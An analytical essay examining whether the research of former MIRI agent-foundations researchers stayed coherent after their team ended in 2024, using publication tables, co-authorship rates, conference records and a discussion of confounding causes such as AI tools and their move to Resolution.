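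Researchers' work can be coherent in several ways. They may share questions, so that one person's answer matters to the others. They may share formal tools, so that one person's theorem can be used in another's proof. Or they may extend, apply or review one another's results. A group can have one kind of coherence without the others. For example, an economist and a physicist who both use probability theory share only a tool. Two people may also both study trust but define it incompatibly, in which case they have only the question in common.

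### Nine papers and posts

The table below covers work from mid-2022 to late 2026 by Garrabrant, Demski and Eisenstat, the three members known to be still working on agent foundations. It lists papers, and also posts that set out a theory, a research plan or a detailed review. The least familiar item is *Communication & Trust* (2025), Demski's second paper since leaving MIRI. His first, *Understanding Trust*, treated self-modification as a separate kind of action that always works. In the second, according to his *Understanding Trust Project Update*, every action has some chance of disrupting the agent's computation.

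| Date | Work | Members | Connection to another member's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | *Meaning & Agency* | Demski | Takes the term "endorse" from Garrabrant |
| November 2024 | *Seeking Collaborators* | Demski | Reports a result of Eisenstat's on tiling |
| December 2024 | *Factored space models* | Garrabrant, Eisenstat | Joint paper |
| 2025 | *Understanding Trust* | Demski | Sets out Eisenstat's version of logical induction |
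| 2025 | *Condensation: A Theory of Concepts* | Eisenstat | None known |
| 2025 | *Communication & Trust* | Demski | None known |
| November 2025 | *Condensation* (review) | Demski | Reviews Eisenstat's theory |
| January 2026 | *Condensation and relevance* | Demski | Develops Eisenstat's theory |
| 2026 | Survey of open problems in condensation | Eisenstat | Refers readers to Demski's two posts |

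Seven of the nine works have some connection to another member's work, but only one has two members among its authors. The table has only one item from before June 2024, so it can't be used to compare rates before and after that date.

The table also leaves out talks, Benson-Tilsen's writing and nearly all of the members' shorter posts. Demski alone had written more than two hundred of these by the end of 2024. Including them would make the share of connected works much lower. For example, Demski published a post every day in November 2025, and the table includes only one of them. If none of the other 29 drew on a colleague's work, adding them would change the share from seven in nine to seven in 38.

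Earlier papers provide a slightly better baseline for joint authorship. At least two well-known works from before June 2024 had more than one author who was probably on the team at the end: *Logical Induction* in September 2016, by Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and others, and *Embedded Agency* in 2019, by Demski and Garrabrant. That is about one every four years. At the same pace, one would expect about 0.6 joint works in the 29 months since the team ended. If they appear at random, the chance of seeing none at all is

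e^(−0.6) ≈ 0.55

so even a complete lack of joint papers would have been weak evidence that the team had fragmented.

Author lists also leave out a lot of collaboration. Garrabrant is the only author of the 2021 paper on finite factored sets, but he and colleagues later wrote that he and Eisenstat had worked out the ideas together. Demski is not an author of *Logical Induction*, though he told donors that Garrabrant's history of the result mentions him repeatedly.

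### Separate agendas before June 2024

*Embedded Agency* had given the team a shared statement of its problem. But by the end of 2023, Demski was writing about trust between agents, Garrabrant's best-known recent work was about order in time, and MIRI's website listed Eisenstat's subject as logical uncertainty.

The clearest evidence is a comment on MIRI's newsletter by someone who was helping the team find a fiscal sponsor in June 2024. The commenter wrote that the team "has not cohered around a leadership structure or agenda yet". The remark was about plans for a new organisation, and people who have just lost their jobs may need more than a few weeks to agree on those. Still, if the researchers had shared a strong agenda at MIRI, they would already have had one for the new organisation.

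The work did become more fragmented afterward, or at least the fragmentation became visible. By December 2024 Demski knew of no other researcher from the MIRI years who was still working on trust and self-modification. He did not say when the others had moved on, but he thought part of the reason was that many people expected superintelligence within a few years. That expectation would have discouraged someone on a MIRI salary just as much, so the loss of interest in his subject is poor evidence about the effect of ending the team.

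About a year later, Demski's questions began to change. In January 2026 he hoped that researchers might soon be able to define agency, alignment and corrigibility in a formalism that allows for changes in an agent's concepts. He based most of this hope on Eisenstat's theory, and he now expected his former colleague's work to supply definitions that his own research on trust would need.

Garrabrant's work overlaps with theirs too, though less closely. In a joint paper, he, Eisenstat and others suggest that a theory of causes at several levels of detail could help researchers understand agents as systems best described by their goals. The theory might also help with systems that have no clear levels, such as a language model that reasons about its own reasoning. Shallow Review, the survey of AI safety research, lists that paper, Eisenstat's theory and Demski's review of it among eight works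 under one agenda. This is an outsider's classification, and it also includes research by people who never worked at MIRI, but it suggests that a reader in 2025 could see a common subject in the three researchers' publications.

Resolution's new team still has separate projects, so its members haven't merged their agendas. Gillen lists work the team wants to build on, including logical induction, reflective oracles, factored space models and infra-Bayesianism. The list is closer to a shared background, which the members already had in 2024, than to a shared research question, because it is so broad.

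### Different mathematics

The members' formal tools had little in common before the team ended, and that hasn't changed. Logical induction is the main exception. Garrabrant was its lead author, Eisenstat used it to get a limited result about self-trust, and Demski wants to prove a better one. In December 2024 Demski also hoped to extend it to agents with different concepts. One of his ideas, which he called murky and speculative, was to represent a new concept as a new stock in the theory's market of beliefs.

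By late 2025 he was looking to condensation for help with that problem. He had replaced one colleague's tool with another's, and both tools came from members of the same team.

The theories mostly use different vocabularies: information for condensation, factors and histories for factored space models, and the expected value of actions for Demski's theorems about trust. The factored space paper cites 27 works, and only one, Garrabrant's 2021 paper, is by a member of the team. This is partly because it was written for specialists in causality, but it also means that a reader can follow the paper without knowing any of the team's other work.

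Nothing in the table combines two of these three frameworks. A theorem about when one agent can trust another that uses different concepts would combine two of them, and Demski's plan eventually requires a result like this. If the Resolution team proves one, that will be much better evidence of coherence than any number of citations.

### Who builds on whom

Demski's two posts on condensation include his own research. He had thought for some time that computer science needed a general theory of data structures to go with its theory of algorithms. In his review, he called Eisenstat's work the first thing he had seen that felt like progress towards one. He then used this idea to question Eisenstat's assumptions about how a mind retrieves information.

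Demski's follow-up, which came out of conversations with Eisenstat, proposes a repair to the version of the theory for computer files, where no file can be shorter than one bit. It allows symbols of different lengths, so that a symbol of probability *p* takes −log₂ *p* bits. Each of three equally likely kinds of weather would then take about 1.58 bits, and a toss that almost always lands heads would take almost no bits when it does. The repair that Gillen credits to Eisenstat also relies on probabilities. It is hard to tell who thought of what, which is common in close collaboration. At the time, Demski had his own grant and no employer.

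However, six of the seven connected works in the table involve Demski. In five of them, Demski uses or discusses something by Garrabrant or Eisenstat. The sixth is Eisenstat's survey, which refers to Demski's posts. The seventh is the factored space paper, whose main ideas date from 2021. Garrabrant has no later item. So the evidence that members kept building on one another's work is mostly about Demski and Eisenstat.

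The members also found collaborators elsewhere. The two multi-author papers in the table have six co-authors from outside the 2024 team, including two of the four students Demski took on in early 2025. As that project was ending, Demski reported that most of the group planned to keep meeting every Thursday, and the meetings were still running in January 2026. Gillen was studying Eisenstat's theory before the two became colleagues. Gillen and Chiang published their summary of it in March 2026, about six months before Gillen announced the Resolution team. This order suggests that shared research helped bring the new team together, and that the team had some of its coherence before its members shared an employer.

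### Meeting at conferences

Former colleagues could also meet at two conference series. ILIAD, held each summer in Berkeley, covers mathematical alignment research in general. The other is smaller and deals only with agent foundations.

| Conference | Dates | Size | Part played by members of the 2024 team |
|---|---|---|---|
| ILIAD | 28 August to 3 September 2024 | About 120 attended | Garrabrant a confirmed speaker; paper by Demski |
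| Agent Foundations, Pittsburgh | 3 to 7 March 2025 | 30 to 40 planned | Not documented |
| ILIAD 2 | 25 to 29 August 2025 | More than 100 planned | Garrabrant a confirmed attendee; papers by Demski and Eisenstat |
| Agent Foundations, Pittsburgh | 2 to 6 March 2026 | About 35 planned | Not documented |
| ILIAD 3 | 3 to 7 August 2026 | 150 to 200 planned | Not documented |

Most of these figures come from announcements and reflect what the organisers expected, but the 2024 attendance of about 120 comes from Gietelink Oldenziel's later account. Confirmed speakers may have cancelled and authors may not have attended, so there is no proof that all three members were ever in the same room.

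The conference programmes overlap heavily with the team's interests. *Agent Foundations 2025 at CMU* lists 17 possible topics for the meeting at Carnegie Mellon University, including embedded agency, updateless decision theory, logical inductors and reasoning across different sets of concepts. Iliad announced the 2026 meeting as the third in the series, and someone who commented on the 2025 plans had enjoyed a conference in 2023. The field therefore had its own meeting while the team was still at MIRI, and the organisers did not create it to replace the team.

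These conferences can't have replaced daily contact. Each lasts five days, so someone who went to all five would have spent 25 days at them in two years. They may have mattered more as a place to publish. Gietelink Oldenziel wrote that academic journals were not a good place for abstract, long-term alignment research, and that much of the early work had appeared at MIRI or on forums. *Understanding Trust*, *Communication & Trust* and Eisenstat's paper on condensation all came out through ILIAD.

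The feedback was uneven at first. For the 2024 papers, the organisers assigned each author two randomly chosen submissions to review, so people often judged work outside their expertise. For 2025, the organisers planned to match reviewers to papers and pay about $200 for a useful review.

At ILIAD, the team may also have met Daniel Murfet and Jesse Hoogland, who later helped to found its next employer, Resolution. Both were on the published lists for 2024 and 2025, as was Garrabrant. The 2025 announcement named only six confirmed attendees, including all three. The people involved had plenty of chances to discuss a joint team there, though nobody has said that the idea began at ILIAD.

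### Obstacles to a causal conclusion

None of this shows that ending the team made its members' work more coherent, or that it did no harm. The most serious difficulty is their unpublished work. Demski had many unpublished results and ideas just on the topic of trust, and MIRI's secrecy policy hid an unknown amount of other research. Some of the connections that appeared after June 2024 may be old collaborations that only then became public. Dated drafts and internal notes could settle this by showing whether members used one another's results as often in 2022 and 2023 as they did in 2025. If they did, only their openness changed. If they were working alone, Demski and Eisenstat now work more closely than they did on the team.

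Publication delays make the comparison even harder. Garrabrant's framework was public three years before the joint paper based on it. Demski drafted *Understanding Trust* in 2024, and the first ILIAD proceedings appeared more than eight months after the conference. Research that began when the members were apart may therefore come out only in 2027, under Resolution's name. Publication dates alone could completely hide a temporary drop in joint work, so it would help to know when each project started. If joint work became rarer among projects begun between July 2024 and the summer of 2026, and then recovered, the dispersal would be a likely cause.

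With only three people, one person's decision can look like a trend. Demski wrote his review of condensation during his month of daily posts. Without that review, there might be much less evidence that the members stayed close. The case that losing their employer changed them would be more convincing if all three had changed in the same way at about the same time, but so far only Demski clearly has.

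The count also leaves out anyone who changed subject. Benson-Tilsen once worked with Eisenstat on a Bayesian version of logical induction, and his move to gene editing removed a possible collaborator. But he had begun studying gene editing in about 2022, so the team was probably losing him anyway.

AI tools improved greatly over the same period. Demski was already interested in using AI to speed up safety research when he wrote *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* in August 2024. Researchers can build on other people's work more easily when they can use a good model to understand a colleague's forty-page paper or check whether two definitions agree. They may also need their colleagues less, so the tools could have made the work either more or less coherent. Kosoy's group offers a rough test because it had access to similar models and kept a common employer. If its members also began to draw more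 on one another's results as the models improved, better tools would be a more plausible explanation than the dispersal.

Kosoy's group is a poor comparison because it is tiny and was built around a single programme. A better one would be a group like MIRI's, with several theorists and several agendas, that kept its funding after June 2024, but there is no such group. If it had existed and had also moved towards the study of concepts in 2025, the likely cause would be progress in the field. Independence would explain more of the convergence among MIRI's former researchers if the funded group had stayed on its old questions.

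The move to Resolution provides a partial experiment, because Garrabrant, Demski and Eisenstat have now worked together, apart and together again. Many joint papers in the next two years would suggest that a common employer matters, but the move also gave them new colleagues, much more money and better access to AI. Gillen's and Hänni's work would help to separate these causes, since neither of them belonged to the 2024 team. If they collaborate with the other three as much as those three do with one another, the new organisation is probably the reason. If the joint papers come mainly from the original three, their years together at MIRI would be the better explanation.
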